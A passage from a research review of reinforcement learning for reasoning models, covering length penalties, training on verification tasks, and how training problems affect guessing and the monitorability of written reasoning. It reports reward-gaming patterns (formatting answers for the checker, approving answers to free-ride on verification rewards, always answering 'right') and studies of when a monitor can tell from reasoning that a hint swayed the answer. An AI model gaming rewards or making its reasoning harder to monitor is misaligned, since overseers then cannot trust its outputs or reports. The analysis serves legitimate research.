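where the minimum and maximum are the shortest and longest mean lengths in the comparison. The known lengths of the smaller models fix the scale. On AIME 2025, the larger model's answers shrank from 17,888 tokens to about 12,500 over the two stages. On GSM-Plus they grew from 1,373 to about 2,260, an increase of 65% with almost no change in accuracy. In this run, overthinking on easy problems got worse.

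### Certainty and correctness

Bounhar and colleagues also point to the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Early in the first stage, entropy was high, answers were too long and accuracy was low. As answers shortened, entropy stabilised and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose. The team takes this to mean that concision and correctness improve together.

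Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, regardless of which answer is right. On a problem with two candidate answers, a model that gives the right one 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits over its answers. A model that gives the wrong one 90% of the time is much less accurate, but its entropy is only 0.47 bits. A fall in entropy therefore means that a model has become more certain, and finding out whether it is right more often requires a separate test.

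The accuracy curve is such a test, but the token cap may have affected it. If the researchers measured accuracy during training under the training cap, many of the starting model's answers would have been cut off, and accuracy would have risen as more answers fit within the cap. With a cap of 42,000 tokens, the starting model solved more AIME problems than the version from the end of the first stage. The starting model's accuracy also kept rising as the researchers raised the test cap to 32,000 and then 42,000 tokens.

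In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) measured certainty and correctness separately. They trained three starting models under several length penalties of different strengths, kept the rest of the setup the same, and sampled many answers to each test problem. For each problem, they checked whether the most common answer was right and measured the share of samples that disagreed with it.

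Accuracy was often highest at a medium length. When models wrote longer answers, their most common answer was correct on more problems, but their individual answers varied more. Beyond the length where accuracy peaked, the added variation lowered accuracy more than the improvement in the most common answer raised it. Shortening answers in that range can therefore make a model more consistent and more accurate on a single attempt, although its most common answer is correct less often. Very short answers were less accurate and also varied more in three of the four model and test combinations that the researchers examined most closely.

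### A second phase on eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues propose the opposite order, starting with hard problems to build ability, with longer answers as an expected side effect. A short second phase then uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally, so that rewarding success favours shorter answers. They treated the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models as having completed the first phase. They tested the second phase by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight MATH problems, which made its answers much shorter, and repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model.

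Mean length over four tests fell by more than half in the smaller model and by 40% in the larger. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% and from 71.6% to 72.1%. Separating the mathematics tests (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) from the science and engineering questions in MMLU gives a less even picture:

| Model | Mean tokens, four tests | Mean accuracy, three mathematics tests | Accuracy, MMLU science and engineering |
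|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,848 → 3,119 | 62.4% → 60.1% | 40.6% → 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5,249 → 3,149 | 78.5% → 76.7% | 50.7% → 58.1% |

Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics test in both models, but higher MMLU scores raised the averages. Training on eight mathematics problems is very unlikely to have taught the models science. They may instead have learned to finish their answers in a form that the checker could read, because the reward was −1 for an answer without a box and only −0.5 for a wrong answer inside one.

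The second phase also made the smaller model less dependent on random sampling. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the original version scored 70% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024, while the retrained version scored 81% and 23.3%. At the usual temperature, the original had scored slightly higher on both. Temperature zero may reduce accuracy more when answers are long, because a model that starts to repeat itself has no random choice to break the loop.

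GRPO worked less well at shortening answers. On eight MATH problems, training stalled once the model solved every problem on every attempt, because the advantages were then zero. Easy problems can shorten answers under GRPO only while the model still fails some attempts at them.

This study comes closer than *Shorter but not Worse* to comparing problem sets, because the smaller model's answers had grown longer under PPO when it trained on problems it never solved. But the study's harder sets of AIME problems that could sometimes be solved also shortened answers, so a set does not have to be easy to have this effect.

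### Easy and hard problems under a length target

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* directly compares easy and hard training problems. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They classed a problem as easy if more than half of eight attempts at it succeeded, and as hard otherwise. Unlike Bounhar and colleagues, they set an explicit length target. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but a correct answer was rewarded only if it stayed within 4,000.

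Training on the hard problems alone made entropy rise sharply, answers collapse to very short lengths, and accuracy fall on tests such as AMC and OlympiadBench. In an example from the paper, the collapsed model no longer double-checks its work. Training on the easy problems alone was the most stable, and answers shortened smoothly towards the target. On AIME 2025, it did about as well as training on the full collection or slightly better. In repeat comparisons with a target of 8,000 tokens, and with both cap and target at 4,000, hard-only training was also unstable.

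Hard problems therefore made answers shorter in these runs, whereas Bounhar and colleagues attribute longer answers to them. The length target explains much of the difference, because a correct solution of 6,000 tokens received zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. On hard problems, many of the few correct solutions were too long to be rewarded. That left the short ones, some of which were probably lucky guesses, and GRPO gives such rare successes a large advantage. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* also attributes the effect to the scarcity of correct attempts and the normalisation of rewards.

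In all of these runs, the length target pushed answers to become shorter, whether or not the training set included hard problems. Easy problems made the shortening safe because many correct attempts already fit within the target. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't show that they shorten answers without any pressure on length.

Including failed attempts in the loss also mattered. When the researchers excluded all wrong answers, the only contrast left was between short and long correct answers, and after about 400 steps the model stopped reasoning and wrote very short outputs. Capping training outputs at the target length of 4,000 tokens gave the best trade-off between length and accuracy. This cap put pressure on the model similar to that of the 16,384-token cap on Bounhar and colleagues' model.

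### Length habits that carry over

Training only on easy problems also shortened answers to hard AIME problems. Although the training used only mathematics, answers on the programming test LiveCodeBench changed in much the same way as answers in mathematics.

Wu and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the easy problems and tested them in ten private domains outside the training data. The reasoning model's answers became shorter in all ten domains, by 6 to 16%. Their mean length fell by 13%, from 9,285 to 8,077 tokens, compared with a drop of about 14% on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell from 30.7% to 30.0%. The model tuned for ordinary instructions gave answers that were a third shorter, and its accuracy fell from 25.2% to 24.9%. The team does not name the domains, so it is unclear how much they differ from mathematics.

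These results make it more puzzling that answers on GSM-Plus grew longer in *Shorter but not Worse*. If learning to answer briefly carries over so readily across subjects and levels of difficulty, a cap on long answers should have shortened the short ones too. Perhaps a high cap mostly teaches a model to end long searches sooner, which would not shorten answers that contain no long search.

Shortening answers may reduce the range of problems a model can solve, even when its average accuracy doesn't fall. Across the seven Qwen3 models the team trained, average accuracy on AIME 2025 held level or rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell in three models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. Most of these changes amount to one or two problems out of 30, so they are weak evidence that shortening has this effect.

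### Penalties that depend on difficulty

An explicit penalty can apply the most pressure where extra text is least useful. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced Adaptive Length Penalties (ALP), which charge more per token when the model solves a problem more often. In the form that Nohara and colleagues use, an attempt of L tokens earns

$$r = c - \beta\,L\,\max\left(s, \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

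where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the share of the group that is correct, K is the size of the group, and β sets the overall strength. With Xiang and colleagues' values of β = 10⁻⁷ and K = 16, an extra 4,000 tokens cost 0.0004 on a problem that the model always solves and 0.000025 on one that it solves once in 16 attempts.

These amounts are small next to a reward of 1, but they determine the advantages when every attempt in a group is correct. The rewards then differ only because of length, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. An attempt's advantage is therefore the mean length minus its own length, divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. Both β and the solve rate cancel out. Plain GRPO learns nothing from problems the model always solves, but with the length term added, training on them favours shorter answers at full strength.

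The same cancellation occurs when every attempt fails. The shortest failure then gets the highest advantage, so ALP's leniency on hard problems disappears on the hardest ones. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator weakens this effect somewhat. In groups with mixed results, a penalty of this size has little effect. An implementation could avoid the problem by skipping the penalty whenever no attempt succeeds.

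Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematical reasoning model, with ALP for 100 steps. When test answers were capped at 4,096 tokens, mean answer length on MATH-500 fell from 2,326 to 646 tokens, and accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, mean length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 tokens, and accuracy went from 22% to 24%. The relative cut was larger on MATH-500, the easier test, which is the opposite of the pattern in *Shorter but not Worse*. However, the original model's AIME answers often reached the cap, so the comparison does not show that ALP preserves accuracy when a model can write longer answers.

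After training, the model spent 21% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before. Answers were 49% as long as before. The researchers also counted phrases associated with different behaviours. Verification phrases fell from 7.1 to 2.4 per answer and backtracking phrases from 34.9 to 13.3, which are declines of about 31% and 22% per token. Exploration and repetition fell roughly in line with length. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the penalty removed checks faster than other text. They do not show whether those checks were redundant.

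*PACE* (2026) explains why a single fixed length penalty does not suit both easy and hard problems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts α, the shortest correct solution, at L tokens, earns more than an immediate wrong answer only when α is below 1/L. For a 20,000-token solution, α must be below 0.00005, so 1,000 unnecessary tokens on an easy problem lower the reward by less than 0.05. *PACE* therefore scales the penalty by the pass rate. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the same mismatch.

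Methods differ in how they treat wrong answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only answers near the cap, and it reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems but always applies the full penalty to wrong ones. Most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so even this method puts considerable pressure against long reasoning where a model may need it.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares shorter and longer attempts at the same questions. Accuracy barely changed with length on easy questions, where it stayed high, or on the hardest, where it stayed low. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the mean length of correct attempts. The paper recommends aiming length control at this middle group, where length affects accuracy most. If the aim is to save tokens without losing accuracy, though, its results favour shortening answers to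 easy questions.

Too strong a penalty can still reduce accuracy. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy fell when the penalty was stronger than the best setting. On Qwen3-1.7B, the model without a penalty did as well as the best ALP setting or slightly better, so the right strength has to be found separately for each model.

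A problem's solve rate is also an imperfect guide to how much text it needs. A long calculation that the model never gets wrong receives the maximum penalty, even though each step may be necessary. Keeping easy problems in the set avoids this risk because it does not reward brevity for its own sake. But it gives developers little control over how much answers shrink, and it uses part of training on problems the model has less to learn from.

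## Whether training on verification and critique tasks makes models check their own work

In ordinary RLVR, a model learns to check its work only if checks happen to accompany correct answers. Developers can also reward checking directly by adding problems that ask whether a given solution is right. This could make the model better at judging solutions when asked, more likely to check its own work unprompted while solving a problem, or able to correct more of its wrong answers. Most reported gains are in judging solutions when asked.

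### How to build a verification problem

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, describe a method called RISE that builds verification problems from the model's own attempts. The model attempts an ordinary mathematics problem, and a program marks the result. The training code then puts the problem and the attempt into a new prompt and asks for a rating, which the program already knows. An item built from one of the answers in the paper would read roughly like this:

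> Question: Find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2.
>
> Response: 222 is even and its digits add up to 6, so it is a multiple of 30. The answer is 222.
>
> Task: Rate the response 1 if its boxed answer is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if there is no boxed answer.

The correct rating is −0.5, because 222 is not divisible by 5 (the right answer is 2220). A model that gives this rating earns the full reward, whatever reasons it offers.

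If most of the attempts a model judges are right, training can push it towards always answering "right", which scores 90% when 90% of the attempts are right. Suppose a model under GRPO ignores the attempt and answers "right" in four of eight verdicts. The advantages of those four verdicts add up to +4 if the attempt is right and −4 if it is wrong. With 90% right attempts, the average is +3.2 per problem, so "right" becomes more probable whatever the attempt contains. With equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, the two effects cancel, and training reinforces only verdicts that depend on the attempt.

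In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fill each batch with equal numbers of right and wrong attempts and discard problems on which every attempt fails. Liu, Liang and colleagues describe no balancing step.

### Judging a solution when asked

Liu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes with PPO on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5. Each step used eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, plus eight verdicts on each of 128 attempts. The comparison models had the same settings but no verification problems. The first three columns below give averages over five mathematics tests, with each model judging its own solutions. The last column is 100% minus the solving accuracy of the RISE model:

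| Model size | Solving accuracy, without → with verification problems | Verification accuracy, without → with | Score for calling every solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

Verification accuracy rose 2.8-fold in the smallest model, but that model gets most test problems wrong, so it could have scored about as well by rejecting every solution. (The last column is an upper limit, because an answer without a box needs a different rating.) MATH-500 is a better test because about half of the model's solutions there are right. The model judged 75.9% of those solutions correctly, while giving every solution the same verdict would have scored at most 55%. So it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, at least on problems like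 those in its training.

The comparison models scored only slightly higher at verification than at solving, as one would expect of models that call nearly everything right. Solving practice does not always leave judgement so poor, however. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately each model judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

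| Model size | Before training | After solving-only training | After verification-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in verification. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model improved at verification nearly as much when trained to solve problems as when trained to verify.

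The RISE experiments also suggest that a model learns to verify best from its own current attempts. When Liu, Liang and colleagues replaced the model's fresh attempts with stored ones from a finished solving-only model, solving accuracy was about the same but verification accuracy was much lower. Verification also kept improving as the number of verification problems rose from an eighth of the solving batch to its full size, while solving accuracy showed no clear trend.

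### Separate prompts, follow-up turns and single outputs

In RISE, the model judges its attempt in response to a separate prompt that doesn't say the attempt is its own. In another design, it does so in a follow-up turn of the same conversation, where the attempt appears as its earlier message. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes both designs but doesn't test one against the other. In the paper's own method, the model writes its reasoning, answer and verdict in a single output.

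FABSVer was designed to reduce training compute. With N problems, k attempts at each and m verdicts on each attempt, prompting separately for verdicts requires Nk(1 + m) outputs instead of Nk. FABSVer needed 98, 136 and 244 GPU-hours for the three model sizes, compared with 192, 192 and 384 for RISE, a saving of 29 to 49%. But RISE normally judges only 128 of its 8,192 attempts per step, so its verdicts add 12.5% to the number of outputs, and most of the saving must come from something else. RISE also trains PPO's value model, which FABSVer avoids by using GRPO.

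At the three model sizes, FABSVer's average verification accuracy was 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7%, and its solving accuracy was 26.6%, 33.9% and 44.1%, all higher than the published RISE scores. But Pan and colleagues also first fine-tuned the two smaller models on correct answers from the largest, made 16 passes over the data instead of 12, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. Without those resets, the 3-billion-parameter model judged solutions less accurately than its RISE counterpart (70.8% against 74.3%), and RISE solved slightly more problems at the two larger sizes. The single output therefore seems to need less computation, but there is little evidence that models learn more from it.

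The reward also encourages the model to approve some answers that are more likely wrong than right. A right answer earns 1 if the model calls it right and 0.5 if the model calls it wrong, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model calls it wrong and 0 if the model calls it right. If an answer has a probability c of being right, calling it right earns c on average, and calling it wrong earns 0.5c + 0.25(1 − c). Calling it right therefore earns more whenever c exceeds one third, even if c is below one half.

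Early in training, the models judged nearly all their answers correct. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding, because the verification reward rises as the answers improve, even if the models get no better at judging them. The models began to identify their errors only when solving accuracy levelled off. Yu and colleagues' small transformers had shown a similar bias, mostly becoming more likely to accept their own steps.

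### What verification-only training did to solving and length

Chen and colleagues gave their verification-only models no reward for solving problems, yet these models solved about as many as the solving-only ones. Both groups trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO on the DAPO mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model size | Accuracy, solving-only | Accuracy, verification-only | Mean tokens, solving-only | Mean tokens, verification-only |
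|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The researchers argue that practice at judging taught the models to notice likely errors and check only where necessary. That would explain both the accuracy and the shorter answers.

However, solving-only training improved accuracy only slightly in these runs, so verification-only training could match it without teaching the models much about solving. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500, scored on the most common of several answers to each problem, was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving-only training and 55.2% after verification-only training.

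The difference in length also has a simpler explanation. Solving-only training updates the model on its solutions and often lengthens them, while verification-only training updates it on verdicts, so its solutions may have stayed close to their original length. The main comparison leaves out token counts for the untrained models, which would show whether verification practice shortened the solutions.

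A further experiment provides better evidence for the value of verification problems. Chen and colleagues alternated phases of solving with phases of judging, again for 1,000 steps in total. The three models averaged 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% accuracy, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with solving alone. Extra training steps cannot explain the gain, because verification steps replaced solving steps. Mixing both tasks within each step did worse than alternating, and lowered the largest model's accuracy to 37.2%.

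The two methods can use different amounts of compute over the same number of steps. The verification-only method first samples eight solutions to each of 128 problems to have attempts to judge, then samples the same number of verdicts, so it generates twice as many outputs per step as the solving-only method. But the solving-only models wrote much longer outputs by the end of training, so they may have generated more tokens overall.

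RISE's models trained on verification samples in addition to everything the comparison models received. Their solving gains, of 0.4 to 1.2 points, came almost entirely from the AMC test, which has 40 problems. On the other four tests, no model gained more than 0.3 points on average. A solving-only run with 12.5% more attempts might have done as well. These experiments therefore do not show whether training on verification problems improves solving more than using the same compute for more solving practice.

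### Checking without a prompt

Liu, Liang and colleagues also measured how often the models checked their work unprompted, by counting solutions that contained "verify", "verifying", "recheck", "validate" or "re-evaluate". The share of such solutions rose from 7.75% to 7.80% in the smallest model, from 7.85% to 8.94% in the middle one and from 5.45% to 6.50% in the largest. Unprompted checking therefore increased very little, although the same training had raised verification accuracy by 23 to 48 points. Even the middle model's increase is doubtful, because its AMC figures for how often it checked are identical to those for the accuracy of the checked answers, which suggests a copying error.

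The researchers emphasise that checks also became more effective. In the largest model, average accuracy among solutions with a check rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. Most of this rise came from AMC, where the published percentages correspond to 2 correct solutions out of 23 before and 10 out of 26 after. The average over the other four tests rose only from 31.2% to 31.9%.

Training to reason at length is associated with far more unprompted checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions from 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The list of phrases was longer than RISE's, which makes the rates hard to compare between the two studies, but the differences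 between model families are too large to depend much on which phrases were chosen.

The effect in RISE may be weak because a verification prompt explicitly asks for a critique. Training reinforces what the model writes after such a request, but the task does not reward it for interrupting a solution to start a check. Chen and colleagues infer better-timed checks from shorter answers, which is indirect evidence. FABSVer's prescribed format requires a verdict every time, so the verdict's presence doesn't show whether the model checks its work by habit. Like the redundant checks in overthinking, the verdict also comes after the answer, so it cannot change that answer.

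### Turning a wrong answer into a right one

An earlier method, *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), teaches checking and correction together. It first fine-tuned each of three models on about 3,100 to 4,600 demonstrations. In each demonstration, a check follows every solution, and a new solution follows if the check finds an error, for up to four solutions in all. The failed solutions came from the model's own attempts, and the model was trained to imitate only the checks and the final correct solution. Reinforcement learning then rewarded either the final answer alone or every solution and verdict separately.

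Ma and colleagues first compared two ways for a model to check its answer. Existing models tend to solve the problem again and compare the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly judged 91% of right first answers this way but only 57% of wrong ones, plausibly because a second solution repeats the mistake in the first. When it checked without solving the problem again, it correctly judged 83% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. Ma and colleagues used the second method in their demonstrations, even though its overall accuracy was lower (62% against 77%), because a model can get a high overall score by approving most answers.

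They also measured self-correction in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to correct a wrong first answer and less likely to replace a right one with a wrong one, whether it rewarded outcomes or every step. Outcome rewards consistently improved the model's detection of wrong answers, while rewards for every step raised overall verification accuracy more. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve self-correction, although the demonstrations had already taught the model to check after every solution.

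The demonstrations and reinforcement learning contributed different amounts in different models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the demonstrations and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 48.0% to 49.6% and then to 55.0%. Training the Qwen model on an equal number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview raised its accuracy to 80.2%, so most of its gain did not require this particular pattern of checking. The trained models made more attempts at harder problems, but the demonstrations had also paired harder problems with more attempts.

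Chen and colleagues tested whether models would correct mistakes without being taught a fixed pattern for doing so. They collected reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,545 problems, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite it into unfinished solutions with planted mistakes, and had models continue from there. The model trained only on verification reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model and the one trained only on solving, while training only on solving helped only marginally. This is the best evidence that practice at judging solutions changes what a model does while solving. However, a model could also succeed by ignoring the flawed text and starting again, and the mistakes it had to correct were written by GPT-4.1 rather than its own.

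Models can be trained to recover from mistakes in a partial solution. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on data that include partial solutions with one planted error, and rewards only a correct final answer. The model does not have to say whether the partial solution is correct, so it cannot earn reward by guessing that it is wrong.

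### Naming the error and grading proofs

A model can correctly reject an answer for a wrong reason. In the example with 222, it could reject the answer because it thinks 222 is odd and still earn full reward. Asking where the error is makes this less likely. A prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells the model that its solution is wrong and asks for the number of the first step it cannot justify. With ten steps, a random guess is right 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a balanced yes-or-no question.

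Stricter tasks can also leave a model with almost no reward to learn from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a verifier that judges every step of a software agent's work. Rewarding the verifier only when all its verdicts matched the labels gave almost no training signal. If a verifier judged each step correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get all 50 steps of a run right only 0.5% of the time.

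Mathematical proofs need this kind of scrutiny because often there is no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked experts to grade proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. If s is the experts' grade and s′ the prediction, the reward for the grade is

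$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

With this reward alone, the verifier could invent faults without penalty as long as its grade was right. The team therefore trained a second verifier, on expert ratings of critiques, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the reward by this judgement raised the average quality score of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. Since the second verifier supplied both the reward and the quality scores, some of the improvement may reflect quirks in how it scores.

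Training the model to write proofs did not by itself make it a good judge of them. When asked to write and assess a proof in one output, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as such and writes a perfect critique, but nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

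After this training, Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proofs for 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model assessed and revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached eight rounds. Scores improved substantially with more rounds, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. The model had therefore learned to judge and repair its proofs, although it was prompted to make each assessment. The team's own verifier graded these revisions, but human experts confirmed strong results on other competition problems, where the model searched through many more candidate proofs.

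### A model's own errors and those of others

A model may find other models' mistakes and still miss its own. Lu and colleagues tested this on nine sets of problems, using 37 models that had not been specially trained to verify solutions. They measured how much a judge (the model checking the solutions) helps by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the accuracy of the solutions the judge accepts. For example, if a solver is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, half the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 10 percentage points.

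Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from a different model family. In both Qwen families that Lu and colleagues compared before and after reasoning training, the training made models accept more of their own wrong solutions but improved their judgement of other families' work. The team offers two explanations. Models are more likely to accept wrong solutions that resemble what they would have written. Models that check while solving also leave fewer errors for a second check to find, and the errors that remain are likely to be ones their checks cannot detect.

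Training a model to judge its own attempts may reduce its preference for its own errors. RISE models judged their solutions more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o solved more problems. But the RISE models had also learned how often they fail, which helps on tests where most of their solutions are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that practice in judging its own solutions also improved a model's judgement of another model's solutions. To learn whether the preference survives such training, researchers would need to give a trained model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from itself and from others, matched for difficulty, and compare how many wrong ones it accepts from each source.

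## How the problem set affects guessing, shortcuts and the readability of reasoning

Besides affecting how long a model reasons and how often it checks its work, training problems can teach it to answer when it should admit that it can't, or to satisfy a faulty checker without doing the task. One study suggests that they also affect how much the written reasoning reveals about why the model gave its answer.

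### Difficulty and readable reasoning

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, monitorability means how faithfully and informatively a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. To measure it, the researchers added a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours a particular wrong option. A second language model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score for each problem is

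$$\text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_0\times\text{TNR}_1}$$

TPR is the estimated share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor flags. The other two terms are the shares of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag, the first for answers given without a hint and the second for answers given with a hint that the model ignored. A monitor that flags 60% of influenced answers and leaves 90% of each other kind unflagged scores 0.54.

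The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for 400 steps on three sets of mathematics problems. Easy problems had 8 to 16 correct attempts out of 16, hard ones had 1 to 8, and the medium set was mixed. The table shows monitorability after training, by the subject of the test questions:

| Training set | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
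| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The average after hard training is a little over half the average after easy training. Mathematics accounts for about half of the gap, but the average for the other three subjects is also lower after hard training (0.25) than after easy training (0.37).

The researchers suggest that correct answers to hard problems are too rare for training to concentrate the model's outputs on a few consistent patterns of reasoning. In most of their other tests, versions of a model with lower entropy were more monitorable, which fits this explanation. But even a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts should produce at least one success in 64% of groups of 16. The 4,096-token cap may have made successes rarer than expected from the pass rates, since the same starting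 model averaged 5,483 tokens on MATH-500 in Wu and colleagues' tests. A run on the hard set with a higher cap would help to separate the effect of the cap from that of the problems' difficulty.

On the medium set, raising the cap lowered average monitorability from 0.36 at 4,096 tokens to 0.34 at 6,144 and 0.29 at 8,192, although the model's accuracy improved slightly. More than half of the drop came from programming questions. The researchers suspect that longer answers contain more diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder for a monitor to follow.

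Monitorability also depended on the type of task. The researchers trained two models on mathematics, programming and science, then for 600 more steps on instruction-following tasks that a program can check. With the instruction tasks, peak monitorability was 0.57 instead of 0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.64 instead of 0.54 for Qwen3-4B. The extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest gains in the other runs came within the first 300 steps.

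The scores may overstate how well the reasoning explains the answer. More monitorable versions attended more to the prompt, but attended less to their reasoning when producing the answer. Because the hints are in the prompt, a model could mention them more often without relying more on its written reasoning. The evidence on difficulty and the token cap comes from a single small model.

### Why answerable problems reward guessing

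Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability q of being right earns q on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing pays however small q is. If a wrong answer costs λ, a guess earns q − λ(1−q) on average and beats abstaining only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%.

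Under GRPO with no such penalty, a group of eight attempts might contain one correct answer, four wrong answers and three "I don't know" responses. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts each get −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If no attempt is correct, training discourages neither, so the pressure against abstaining comes from problems that the model sometimes solves. As with length, the habit of guessing can then spread to other questions through the shared weights.

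Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three tests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

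The same pressure applies when a user reveals a problem over several messages. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) points out that rewarding only accuracy encourages a model to attempt a full solution at every turn, even when it lacks information.

### Adding problems that have no answer

Shi and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. Without the condition that the list starts at 1, the answer can't be determined. Only a refusal earned a reward of 1 on the unanswerable problems, while a refusal on an ordinary problem still earned 0.

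In the main comparison, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set. The table compares models trained without and with them. The last column averages the changes on five mathematics tests:

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | −3.6 points |
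| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | −2.2 points |

A 1% share of unanswerable problems had little effect on any model. The average refusal rate of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose to about 90% only when the share reached 30%. At 50%, accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in the Llama model.

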